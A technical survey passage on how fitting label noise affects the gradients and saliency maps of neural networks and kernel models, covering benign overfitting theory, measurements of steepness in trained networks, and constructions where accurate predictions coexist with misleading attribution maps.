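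Under these conditions the excess risk stays above a fixed multiple of $\sigma^2$ however large $n$ becomes. To fit the noise, the learned function must differ substantially from the true function at a fixed share of the training points. Because its derivatives are limited, it cannot return to the true function immediately, so each deviation adds error across a surrounding region with a volume of order $1/n$. Together, the order $n$ such regions cover a fixed share of the space. Haas and colleagues extend the result to the kernels that describe very wide ReLU networks, consistent with the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues saw in experiments.

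Even a moderate norm in this theorem can be large, because the smallest interpolating norm grows with $n$. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an interpolant's norm is $\gamma$ times the minimum, its excess risk is at least a constant times a negative power of $\gamma$, so the guarantee weakens for rougher interpolants. When the norm uses squared derivatives up to second order in three dimensions, the power is −6, so doubling the norm cuts this lower bound by a factor of 64.

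For the positive half, Haas and colleagues build an interpolant that does overfit benignly. They take an ordinary smooth kernel $\tilde k$ and add a low, extremely narrow bump of height $\rho$. If the narrow bumps are so thin that none reaches another training point, interpolation gives

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, \tilde k(x, x_i) + \rho \sum_i a_i\, \check k(x, x_i), \qquad a = (\tilde K + \rho I)^{-1} y,$$

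where $\check k$ is the narrow bump scaled to height 1, and $\tilde K$ contains the values of $\tilde k$ between training points. The first sum is exactly ridge regression, a standard regularised method that does not fit the noise. At training point $i$ it falls short of the label by $\rho a_i$, and the narrow bump there supplies precisely that amount. Away from the training points, the second sum is practically zero.

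In their theorem, the width of the bumps shrinks slightly faster than $n^{-2/d}$, the typical distance between the closest two of $n$ random points. The bumps then occupy less than about $1/n$ of the space, so a new input rarely lands on one. Haas and colleagues call the resulting function spiky-smooth. The idea goes back at least to *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015), which describes averaged ensembles of trees as "spiked" around noise points and smooth elsewhere.

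The neural network version changes only the activation function. In place of $\max(0, x)$, each neuron computes approximately

$$\max(0, x) + 0.014\,\sin(100x + \pi/4).$$

Haas and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 20,000 such neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. It fitted every point and its test error stayed close to the optimum, while the same network with plain ReLU overfitted harmfully. The neurons' oscillations add up to a spike at each training point and nearly cancel between those points. Deleting the sine term after training leaves the smooth signal. The sine term is tiny, but its slope reaches 1.4, compared with 1 for the ReLU. A low test error therefore does not guarantee that the oscillations cancel well enough to keep noise out of the gradients.

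### Spikes and ripples

The third premise of the explanation of noisy maps is that new inputs fall where the function is steep or rough. Neither theorem guarantees this. The law of robustness bounds a maximum, and a single steep point next to one training example would satisfy it. The result of Haas and colleagues concerns an average that narrow spikes can dominate, and their construction meets the requirement with spikes alone. Both results are also compatible with small ripples over the whole input space.

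Fitting wrong labels with spikes would leave the saliency maps unchanged at practically every new input. In 100 dimensions, the chance that a new random point on the sphere falls into a given cap of the network of Bubeck and colleagues is below $10^{-30}$. Adding those caps to a smooth and accurate function, with each scaled to the error in its training label, gives a function that fits every wrong label and has the smooth function's gradient at practically every new input. Fitting label noise therefore does not by itself require noisy saliency maps, at least when the network is large enough and the inputs are far enough apart.

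Several standard learning rules, including minimum-norm regression, don't produce such spikes. Bubeck and colleagues show that when the inputs are random and their dimension is well above $n$, the minimum-norm solution fits labels of +1 and −1 with a slope of at most $\sqrt{2n}$, or about 45 for 1,000 examples. Dohmatob proves that any linear model that memorises noisy labels has a slope at least of order $\sqrt{n}$ times the amount of noise it has fitted, so no linear model can fit them with a much smaller slope.

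Ordinary kernel interpolation in a fixed dimension produces ripples. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, derives lower bounds for the interpolation error in norms that include derivatives. For a Sobolev kernel with $s$ above 1, these bounds imply that the average squared error of the gradient grows almost as fast as $\sigma^2 n^{2/d}$. The two-point argument gives the same rate, since neighbouring training points are about $n^{-1/d}$ apart and their labels differ by about $\sigma$. In two dimensions, the squared error grows almost in proportion to the number of examples. The ripples are about as wide as the gaps between training points, so they also affect ordinary test inputs.

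In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) directly analyse the gradient at a fresh test input for models closer to neural networks. They multiply its norm by the length of the input so that the scale of the data does not matter. One of their models is a random-features network, a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and trained output weights. With common activation functions such as tanh, the scaled gradient grows at least like $n^{1/6}$, and adding neurons does not prevent this. The proof shows that the fitted noise alone contributes enough to cause this growth. The result covers networks with far more neurons than examples or input dimensions, and requires $n$ to grow more slowly than $d^{3/2}$.

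Their other model is the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a wide network whose weights barely move during training. With an activation function that is symmetric around zero, such as $x^2$, the gradient at test inputs shrinks as the network grows, at the law of robustness rate of $\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to a logarithmic factor. In simulations with tanh, the gradient levelled off at about ten times its value for $x^2$, and a difference remained on photographs and handwritten digits. The choice of activation function can thus give models that fit the same noisy labels very different gradients at new inputs. This could explain part of the spread in map quality among the 327 networks of Majdandzic and colleagues, which used different activation functions.

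## What measurements of trained networks show about memorisation and steepness

In principle, a network can fit wrong labels with narrow spikes, with ripples everywhere or with very little steepness. Several groups have measured how steepness in trained networks changes with label noise, network size or training time. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some measured the slope of the network's output scores and others the slope of the training loss. Most took their measurements at training inputs, although people usually draw attribution maps for new inputs.

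### The slope of the loss and the slope of the score

A saliency map normally shows the slope of a class score $f$. The loss depends on the input only through the scores. With two classes, labels $y$ of +1 or −1, and the usual loss $L = \log(1 + e^{-yf})$, its slope is

$$\nabla_x L = -y\,q\,\nabla_x f, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{yf}},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the class other than the label. When the network is confident in the label, $q$ is close to zero and the loss is nearly flat, however steep the score is. Suppose that further training triples every score, and therefore every score slope. One example has a score of 2 in favour of its label, and another has a score of 2 against it:

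| Slope | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score, both examples | 1 | 3 |
| Loss, example that agrees with its label | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Loss, example that contradicts its label | 0.88 | 2.99 |

The curvature of the loss behaves similarly. Inside each linear piece of a ReLU network, it is $q(1-q)$ times the squared slope of the score. A network that has memorised its training set is confident about nearly every training label, including the wrong ones, so $q(1-q)$ is close to zero at nearly every training input. A flat loss there is therefore weak evidence that the score has a shallow slope.

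In two studies of nearly identical convolutional networks, both trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, late training appeared to smooth the network or steepen it slightly, depending on which slope was measured. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) measured the average slope of the loss at training inputs. In networks large enough to fit every label, this slope rose and then fell during training. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) measured the slope of the output scores, also at training inputs. That slope levelled off once the network had fitted all the labels, then rose slightly.

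### Wider networks are less steep

As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit every training label. In 2023, Gamba and colleagues trained networks of different widths, the widest 64 times as wide as the narrowest. They measured the largest change in the ten class scores per unit change in the input, averaged over many inputs. This slope rose up to the threshold and fell beyond it, and so did the slope of the loss.

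They then repeated the measurement on test images and pictures of random noise, and again found a peak at the threshold. This result bears directly on saliency maps because it concerns scores at new inputs. A network just large enough to memorise its training set should be steeper around new images than one many times wider. This agrees with the law of robustness.

The peak can also occur without artificially wrong labels. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks of 16 widths on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, without adding label noise. The largest score slope over the training inputs again peaked near the threshold. A network barely large enough to fit the training set may become steep because it has to fit unusual but correctly labelled images.

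Khromov and Singh's measure could miss steeper places away from the training data. They checked this on a toy problem with 45 points in a plane, drawn from three overlapping classes. The largest slope at a training point was 136, and a search over a million points in the plane found 144. The steepest places lay along the boundaries between the classes, close to the training points. In another check, they added test inputs and about a million mixtures of inputs to a training set of 4,000, and the estimate stayed much closer to its original value than to the theoretical upper bound. The largest slope near the data is therefore probably about the same for training and test inputs, although the typical slope may still differ.

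### Steepness grows during training even with clean labels

Khromov and Singh also tracked the slope during training. On a small data set of one-dimensional signals with clean labels, the largest score slope grew 63-fold in a network with 256 hidden units and 40-fold in one with 65,536. Some of this growth could come from rising confidence, because larger scores keep lowering the usual classification loss. But the slope also grew when they trained with squared error, which larger scores do not keep lowering. They found growth on ImageNet too, with both a convolutional network and a transformer.

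Networks usually start out close to a constant function, so they must become steeper to learn anything. A steeper function late in training therefore does not show that the network has memorised noise. A useful comparison needs a second network trained for just as long on clean labels.

When labels are noisy, the effect of long training on a network's steepness depends on the network's size. In 2023 experiments by Gamba and colleagues, networks near the interpolation threshold kept getting steeper for as long as their training error fell. Much wider networks fitted the same labels in fewer epochs, and their slopes barely changed after that.

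### More label noise at a fixed size

To isolate the effect of label noise, Khromov and Singh trained networks of 15 widths on CIFAR-10 and, at each width, changed only the labels, using 11 noise levels from clean to completely shuffled. At a given width, the largest score slope at the training inputs first rose with the amount of noise and then fell. Their explanation is that fitting more wrong labels takes a steeper function until the network runs out of capacity. Beyond that point the network can only approximate the labels, and the best approximation to purely random labels is a constant function, which has no slope. In wider networks, the slope began to fall at higher noise levels. The widest also fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

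This result supports the premise that fitting label noise makes real networks steeper. However, the largest slope over 50,000 images may occur at a single mislabelled image, so the experiment does not show whether the function is steeper around ordinary new images.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Khromov and Singh. Dherin and colleagues' measure, geometric complexity, is the mean squared slope of the scores over the training inputs. It fell as they increased the share of noisy labels, both for a residual network on CIFAR-10 and for a fully connected network on handwritten digits. Both studies used training inputs, so the choice of inputs does not explain the disagreement. One difference is that Dherin and colleagues averaged the slopes, while Khromov and Singh took the largest.

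When the slope is measured may matter more. In a related experiment on regularisation, Dherin and colleagues measured it when test accuracy was at its highest. If they did the same for label noise, most of their networks had probably not yet memorised the wrong labels. At that stage, label noise mainly lowers confidence. With two classes and a fraction $\eta$ of the labels flipped, the score that minimises the expected loss is $\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$, or 4.6 for 1% noise and 1.4 for 20%. Smaller scores generally come with smaller slopes. The two results are compatible if label noise flattens a network at first and steepens it once the network starts to memorise.

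"Label noise" can mean wrong labels that stay fixed throughout training or labels that are changed at random as training proceeds. Dherin and colleagues explain their result partly by earlier work on the second kind, which acts as a regulariser. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) analyse training in which a small random share of the labels is flipped afresh at every step. They prove that, for a two-layer network on inputs with a weak signal, this prevents the network from memorising irrelevant parts of the inputs and makes its test error small. Under ordinary gradient descent, the network memorises those parts and has a test error of at least 24%. Because a network cannot memorise a label that keeps changing, a finding that label noise makes networks smoother is little evidence about fixed wrong labels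 in a data set, unless the experimenters kept the noise fixed too.

### The surroundings of mislabelled examples

The spiky functions that theorists have constructed return to the correct answer a short distance from each wrong label. Gamba and colleagues tested in 2022 whether large networks do the same. They trained convolutional networks of 64 different widths for 4,000 epochs and examined correctly and wrongly labelled training images separately. They made a series of slightly altered versions of each image by deleting progressively more of its fine detail. They then recorded the loss, its slope, its curvature and how often the network still predicted the training label along each series.

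Networks near the interpolation threshold roughly fit the spike picture. Their loss rose quickly around each training image, and more quickly around mislabelled ones. In the widest networks, the loss was almost flat around both correctly labelled and mislabelled images. These networks still confidently predicted the wrong label for altered versions of a mislabelled image. The pattern also held for residual networks trained with more typical settings, and the peak in sharpness at the threshold appeared even when every training label was random.

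The flat loss is weak evidence by itself, because the networks were confident. The persistence of the wrong label is stronger evidence, because it concerns the prediction rather than the size of a gradient. It counts against very narrow spikes, at least in the directions that the alterations covered, but the scores could still be steep around mislabelled images. The 2023 study found that score slopes fall with width, but it averaged over the whole training set and did not separate the mislabelled images.

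It is also unclear how far the wrong label extends. All the altered images were near-copies of a training image, whereas a typical test image is much further away. Gamba and colleagues corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. As the networks grew past the threshold, test error fell again for the untouched classes but not for the corrupted ones. The memorised labels therefore affected predictions on new images, although with most of a class mislabelled, the label errors were not isolated. If a test image lies in a region where the wrong label extends, its map might look clean and still explain the wrong class.

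Other researchers use the curvature of the loss to find memorised examples. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023), Garg, Ravikumar and Roy averaged the curvature at each training input over all of training and found that high values picked out mislabelled and atypical images. Ravikumar and colleagues later used this curvature in a theoretical upper bound on how strongly a network memorises an example. These findings can be consistent with the flat loss in the widest networks because the curvature is averaged over training. An example that the network fits late may have a sharply curved loss for much of training and a flat one at the end. High average curvature therefore marks an example that was hard to learn, but does not necessarily mean that the trained network's function is rough around it.

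### Changes of prediction near new inputs

Another approach is to look for a tiny change to an input that alters the predicted class. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) searched for such changes around validation images, moving each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. They call the share of images for which such a change exists the critical sample ratio. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the ratio was higher when more of the training labels were random. It rose most as a network went from fitting the real pattern to fitting the noise.

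On training images, however, the same measure first rises and then falls. Training keeps pushing these images away from the class boundaries even after the network classifies them correctly. An experimenter who measured only training images could conclude that late memorisation makes the function simpler.

The ratio depends on the score margin as well as the slope. The distance from an input to the nearest class boundary is roughly the margin divided by the slope, so a margin of 2 with a slope of 10 and a margin of 1 with a slope of 5 both give 0.2. Noisy labels may therefore bring boundaries closer just by lowering confidence. Arpit and colleagues also report a gradient that they call loss-sensitivity, which is easy to mistake for steepness. It measures how a change to one training example would have altered the loss later in training, so it reflects the example's influence on learning rather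 than the slope of the trained network. On real data a minority of examples have a large loss-sensitivity, and on random data nearly all do.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, compared how label noise affects ordinary test error and adversarial error, the share of test inputs that an attacker can get misclassified with a small change. They made a simple data set of 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1. They flipped some of the labels, trained the network to fit all of them if it could, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. With strong pixel noise, test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error jumped. With weak pixel noise, the examples were too similar for the network to memorise the flipped labels, and both errors stayed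 low. On the full set of handwritten digits, adversarial error again rose much faster with label noise than test error did.

They also looked at the network's internal representation of the simple data. Most successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples, and there were far fewer of them early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. This links the vulnerability to memorisation more directly than the error curves do.

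Their theorem explains why such examples can exist. Suppose all inputs fall into $k$ equally likely clusters of radius $\rho$, each belonging to one class, and a fraction $\eta$ of the training labels is wrong. With

$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

training examples, every cluster contains a mislabelled one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Any classifier that fits the training set then gives a wrong answer within $2\rho$ of every input. For 100 clusters, 1% label noise and $\delta = 0.01$, about 92,000 examples are enough.

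The theorem covers every interpolating classifier, even one that is correct everywhere except at the mislabelled points. Such a classifier would have clean gradients at practically all new inputs and still count as fully vulnerable. Adversarial error therefore shows that a wrong answer exists near the test input, but the gradient at that input need not point towards it. Sanyal and colleagues note, however, that real networks are much more vulnerable than memorised labels alone would make them, and that removing the noisy labels does not make them robust.

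Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, prevents some memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the digits. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one missed 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. About 8,100 labels were wrong, so the adversarially trained network still memorised most of the noise. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports that mistakes by human labellers harm robustness less than uniformly random mistakes at the same rate. Experiments with random flips may therefore overstate the effect in real data sets.

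### Can a network keep memorised noise away from new inputs?

Some recent evidence suggests that a large network may partly recover from fitting wrong labels. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs. It then fitted the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. After that the test loss fell again, although the network still had the wrong labels memorised. The two smaller networks fitted the noise about as well, but their test loss did not recover.

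In the deeper layers of the largest network, correctly classified test images produced average activations close to those of correctly labelled training images and unlike those of mislabelled ones. If test images take a different path through the network from the memorised mislabelled images, memorising those images may have little effect on the gradients at test images. But Kubo and colleagues measured activations, not gradients. One of the smaller networks showed a similar separation without the recovery in test loss, so separation alone does not make overfitting benign.

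Linear models cannot have this protection, because their gradient is the same at every input. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that the minimum-norm solution is always vulnerable to adversarial changes when it overfits benignly, even if the true function is robust. Ridge regression does not remove the problem, because under certain conditions no single regularisation strength keeps both the ordinary and the adversarial error small.

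The earlier illustration of benign overfitting shows the size of the effect. With $n = 1{,}000$ examples and a total variance of $ps^2 = 10$ in the uninformative directions, the fitted noise shifted a typical prediction by only $0.1\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the label noise. The part of the weight vector that stores this noise has a squared length of about

$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{ps^2} = \frac{1{,}000\,\sigma^2}{10} = 100\,\sigma^2,$$

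so its length is $10\sigma$. Moving an input by 0.1 along this vector, about 3% of the length of its uninformative part, changes the prediction by a full $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ and the weight on the informative direction are both 1, fitted noise makes up 99% of the squared length of the gradient.

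## How gradients can be wrong when predictions are right

A regression can predict well with a gradient that is almost all noise. Test error depends on the function's values at the test inputs, whereas a saliency map shows its slopes there, and a small error in the values doesn't limit the error in the slopes. A wrong slope affects the output in proportion to the distance over which it persists. If a slope is wrong by 3, the output is off by 0.3 after a distance of 0.1, but only by 0.003 after 0.001. The distance may be short because the function soon turns back, which makes it rough, or because real inputs hardly vary in that direction, in which case the function can be smooth.

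### Small ripples with large slopes

Suppose the correct output is $x$ itself and a network has learned

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(300x).$$

Suppose the correct function is $y = x$ and a model learns $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(300x)$. The model's output is never more than 0.01 from the correct value, but its slope, $1 + 3\cos(300x)$, ranges from −2 to 4, while the correct slope is 1 everywhere. At 39% of inputs the model's slope is negative, so an attribution map would show the feature lowering the output even though increasing it raises the correct output. The mean squared error is 0.00005 for the output and 4.5 for the slope, a ratio of $300^2$. A faster ripple can increase this ratio. If the ripple is $0.001\sin(30{,}000x)$, the maximum output error is ten times smaller, but the slope ranges from −29 to 31.

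The negative slopes describe the network accurately, because a very small increase in $x$ does lower its output at those inputs. Over a full ripple, a distance of about 0.02, the output rises by 0.02, as it should. Averaging the slope over more than one ripple gives nearly 1. Fitting label noise can produce such ripples unintentionally, as in the kernel interpolation that Yang analysed.

Large slope errors of this kind do require roughness. Suppose the error in the output never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in either direction and its curvature never exceeds $M$. If the slope is wrong by $s$ at some point, it takes a distance of at least $s/M$ on each side for the slope error to vanish. Over that whole stretch the output error changes by at least $s^2/M$. It cannot change by more than $2\varepsilon$, so

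$$s \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon M}.$$

The first ripple has an output error of at most $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a curvature of at most $M = 900$, which allows a slope error of up to 4.2. The actual maximum is 3. If the curvature were at most 1, the same output error would allow a slope error of only 0.14. So a smooth function that is accurate everywhere also has accurate gradients. But a test set only measures accuracy at inputs like those in the data.

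### A perfectly smooth function with a noisy map

A smaller version of the earlier regression example shows what can happen when the inputs hardly vary in most directions. There are 100 training examples. One informative feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and the label is this feature plus noise of variance 1. Another 10,000 features are irrelevant and have variance 0.0001, so their typical size is 0.01. The three effective-rank ratios are all 0.02 or less, which is close to the benign limit. The model is again the minimum-norm solution, which absorbs the label noise in the irrelevant features. The individual weights and their effect on predictions come out as follows:

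1. The informative feature gets almost the same weight as in ridge regression with a penalty of 1. This is about $100/101 = 0.99$, give or take 0.1 because of the label noise.
2. Each irrelevant weight is a sum of 100 terms, one for each training example. A term is roughly the noise in the example's label, about 1 in size, times the example's value of that feature, about 0.01. The signs are random, so the weight is typically about 0.1. The 10,000 weights together have a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$.
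3. At a new input, each irrelevant feature contributes about $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ to the prediction, again with a random sign. The 10,000 contributions add up to about 0.1, or 0.01 when squared.

The error in the informative weight adds another 0.01. The squared test error is therefore about 1.02, where the lowest any model could reach is 1. The correct gradient has a single nonzero entry, but the learned gradient has an entry near 1 and 10,000 false entries of about 0.1. The false entries account for 99% of its squared length.

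A viewer could still pick out the informative feature in this map, since the largest false score is only about 0.4. But signals in images usually extend over many pixels. If the same signal were spread evenly over 100 pixels, with its strength and total variance unchanged, each pixel's correct weight would be 0.1. The object's scores would then be no larger than those of the speckle around it.

Repeating the calculation without label noise shows where the false scores come from:

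| Quantity | Noisy labels | Exact labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the informative feature | 0.99 ± 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Typical irrelevant weight | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Length of all irrelevant weights | 10 | 0.1 |
| Squared prediction error from irrelevant features | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

Hao and Zhang prove the results in both columns in general form. Without label noise, the minimum-norm solution is a projection of the true weight vector onto the space that the training inputs span, so it cannot be longer than the true vector. With label noise, the prediction error goes to zero under the conditions for benign overfitting, while the length of the learned vector goes to infinity. The noise variance only has to be large compared with the total variance of the weak directions divided by $n$; in the example, these two quantities are 1 and 0.01. Hao and Zhang prove similar results for two-layer networks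 that stay close to their starting weights during training.

The learned function is linear, so its attribution map is noisy even though the function is not rough. Removing roughness therefore does not necessarily clean a map. SmoothGrad would return exactly the same map here, because it would average identical gradients. A map that stays the same when the input changes slightly can still be wrong. The second premise of the benign-overfitting explanation allows for a steep function as well as a rough one, and this function is steep. Its gradient has a length of about 10, compared with 1 for the true function.

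### Why gradient times input helps here

Gradient times input removes nearly all the noise in this example. For a typical input, the informative score becomes about 1, while a typical irrelevant score falls from 0.1 to 0.001 because the slope of 0.1 is multiplied by a feature value of about 0.01. The irrelevant scores' share of the map's total squared size drops from 99% to about 1%.

This works because multiplying by the input gives each slope the same importance that it has for prediction. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of feature $j$. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the expected squared error of the map, summed over the features, is

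$$\mathbb{E}\sum_j x_j^2\,(\hat\theta_j - \theta^*_j)^2 = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(\hat\theta_j - \theta^*_j)^2 = R(\hat\theta),$$

which is exactly the excess risk. An accurate linear model must therefore have an accurate gradient-times-input map on such data. The raw gradient has no such guarantee because its squared error leaves out the factors $\lambda_j$.

The guarantee fails when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Suppose two pixels are both close to 1 and differ by only about 0.01, and the correct output is their average. A model with weights of 5.5 and −4.5 instead of 0.5 and 0.5 makes an error of five times the difference between the pixels, or about 0.05. Gradient times input gives scores of about 5.5 and −4.5, which are as wrong as the gradient. The inputs hardly vary in the difference between the two pixels, but each pixel's own value is close to 1, so multiplying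 by it does not shrink the score. The same problem arises with one-hot encoded DNA, where the letter that is present always has the value 1, so multiplication leaves its gradient unchanged.

### Classifiers with equal predictions and unrelated gradients

A classifier's gradients are less constrained than a regression model's, because its accuracy depends only on which score is highest. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any classifier $H$ that outputs +1 or −1, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label but has the gradient of a different function $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily narrow band around the class boundary. Any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function can serve as $g$, even one unrelated to the task.

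The proof constructs the second classifier's score directly. For a small positive constant $c$, set

$$\hat h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{where } H(x) = +1,\\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{where } H(x) = -1.\end{cases}$$

The first line adds a constant to $g$ that makes it positive everywhere, and the second subtracts a constant that makes it negative everywhere, so the sign of $\hat h$ always agrees with $H$. These constants do not change the gradient, but they would make the score jump at the class boundary. To prevent this, Black and colleagues multiply the score inside the band by a factor that falls to zero at the boundary.

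If $g$ is random speckle, the new classifier has the same accuracy, but its saliency maps are pure speckle at almost every input. A clean pattern for $g$ produces clean maps that are just as uninformative about how the classifier separates the classes. However, the theorem guarantees only that the two classifiers predict the same labels, so their scores and loss may differ a lot. The ripple function is a stronger example in this respect because its output stays within 0.01 of the correct value.

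With several classes, even the exact predicted probabilities do not determine the gradients of the scores. Networks usually turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every score therefore leaves the loss unchanged. If two classes have scores of 2 and −1, the first has a probability of 95%. Adding $5\sin(100x_1)$ to both scores leaves it at 95% but changes each score's slope along $x_1$ by up to 500. Using the gradient of the difference between two scores avoids this ambiguity, because the added function cancels.

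Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier, one can construct another that behaves the same on the data, with the same training, validation and test error, but has arbitrarily manipulated attribution maps. They also manipulated maps in practice for several network architectures and attribution methods. Their concern is deliberate deception, for example by a company that wants to hide what its model relies on, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces misleading maps.

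Black and colleagues studied ordinary training by training 500 networks from different random starting weights on each of their tabular data sets and comparing the networks' saliency maps for the same test input. One data set contained recordings of brain activity, each 178 numbers long, and the task was to recognise seizures. The networks were about 97% accurate, and any 24 of them typically all agreed on 94% of the test inputs. Yet the five highest-scoring features in two networks' maps of the same input overlapped by only 12% on average, compared with 14% for a single network's maps of two different inputs. On a census data set, the overlap between networks was 83%, so the problem is not universal.

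These experiments show that ordinary training can produce networks with very similar predictions and very different gradients, but not that label noise causes the difference. Neighbouring measurements in a recording probably carry much the same information, and different networks may rely on different measurements. Each map could then be correct for its own network and also reflect a real dependence in the task.

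Agreement between retrained networks would not prove much either. Minimum-norm regression has only one solution for a given training set, so computing it twice gives identical maps with the same false scores. Exposing those scores would require training on fresh labels. When Black and colleagues removed a single training example and kept the starting weights, the overlap on the seizure data rose to 25%. Networks trained on nearly the same data can share the effects of the same wrong labels, and comparing the networks would not reveal those effects.

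### Gradients that point away from the data

In the regression example, almost all the noise lies in directions along which the inputs hardly vary. Images may be an extreme case of this. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and researchers often assume that realistic images lie close to a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which a small change produces another realistic image. Slopes perpendicular to this space barely affect test error.

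*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay et al., 2022) argues that attribution maps make more sense to people the more closely they align with the tangent space of the data manifold. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that perfect accuracy does not guarantee this alignment. For any number of dimensions above one, there is a data set and a classifier with zero test error whose gradient lies in the tangent space for just under half of the inputs and is orthogonal to it for just under half.

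The data lie on a closed curve that runs mostly along the edges of a cube. The curve is parallel to the first coordinate axis for half of its length and perpendicular to it for the other half. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, and a small gap in the data around zero separates the classes. The classifier maximises the margin between them. On the data, its gradient is always the same multiple of $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. This vector points along the curve on the parallel stretches and away from it on the perpendicular ones.

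The classifier comes from a standard training criterion, so this result is more relevant to practice than one about a function designed to mislead. The proof uses results about what very wide two-layer networks learn under gradient descent, and Bordt and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on such a problem in a simulation. Still, the curve is highly artificial, and the theorem does not establish how often gradients leave the manifold on real data.

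The gradient in this theorem is nonzero only in the first coordinate, which alone determines the label, so the saliency map is exactly right. No labels are wrong, and the classifier's slope is constant on the data. The theorem shows that a classifier can be accurate without its gradient aligning with the data manifold, but it doesn't show that the saliency map is a poor guide to the task. A gradient that points off the manifold may correctly identify a feature that doesn't vary near the input, so it isn't necessarily attribution noise.

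Measurements on trained networks suggest that input gradients often have large components pointing away from the manifold. Bordt and colleagues generated digit images on a known ten-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixels. For a convolutional network with over 99% test accuracy, the part of the gradient in the tangent space had on average 31% of the full gradient's length, compared with about 10% for a random vector. Since the squared lengths of the two parts add up, the part pointing away from the surface made up roughly nine tenths of the gradient's squared length. This part looked like unrelated spots of positive and negative scores.

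Fitted label noise could cause such spots, but so could the network's random starting weights. Gradient descent does not change the first-layer weights of a fully connected network along a direction absent from every training input, unless training also shrinks the weights. Random starting values in that direction can therefore remain in the gradient even if the labels are clean. However, the alignment that Bordt and colleagues measured declined as the network fitted its labels more closely, and the starting weights alone do not explain that decline.

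### Prediction error and gradient error under label noise

Finding out how often good predictions come with bad gradients requires measuring the prediction error and the gradient error in the same trained model. Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated both in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, for random-features networks, in which only the output weights are trainable. In their setup, the true function varies along only one direction of the input, and the inputs have variance 1 in every direction. Their formulas apply in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and neurons grow in proportion. They derived the formulas partly with non-rigorous methods from statistical physics and found close agreement with simulations.

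Fisher and colleagues mainly study Sobolev training, which teaches a network the correct slopes at the training inputs as well as the correct outputs. The relevant results here come from ordinary training, which they use as a comparison. In one experiment they raised the standard deviation of the label noise from 0 to 1 and used almost no regularisation. Both the prediction error and the gradient error peaked near the interpolation threshold and fell again in larger networks. When the noise was not too strong, networks with far more neurons than examples had the lowest prediction error, and the gradient error behaved similarly. They call this benign overfitting, in the looser sense that larger networks do better despite fitting the noise.

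In this model, good predictions and good gradients largely occur together. But the gradient error also rose with label noise at every network size. Fisher and colleagues attribute this increase to the network's failure to learn the average slope correctly.

Subtracting one of their formulas from the other shows how the two errors are related. Measured against the noise-free truth, and averaged over the random directions in which they test the gradient,

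$$\text{gradient error} = \text{prediction error} + A + c\,\|w\|^2.$$

Here $w$ is the vector of output weights. The constant $A$ depends only on the true function and is zero if that function is linear. The constant $c$ depends on the activation function and is $1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.16, for ReLU. Label noise therefore increases the gradient error through both the prediction error and the longer weight vector needed to fit the noise. The second contribution is large near the interpolation threshold but shrinks in much wider networks, which can spread the same fit over more neurons and so have a shorter weight vector.

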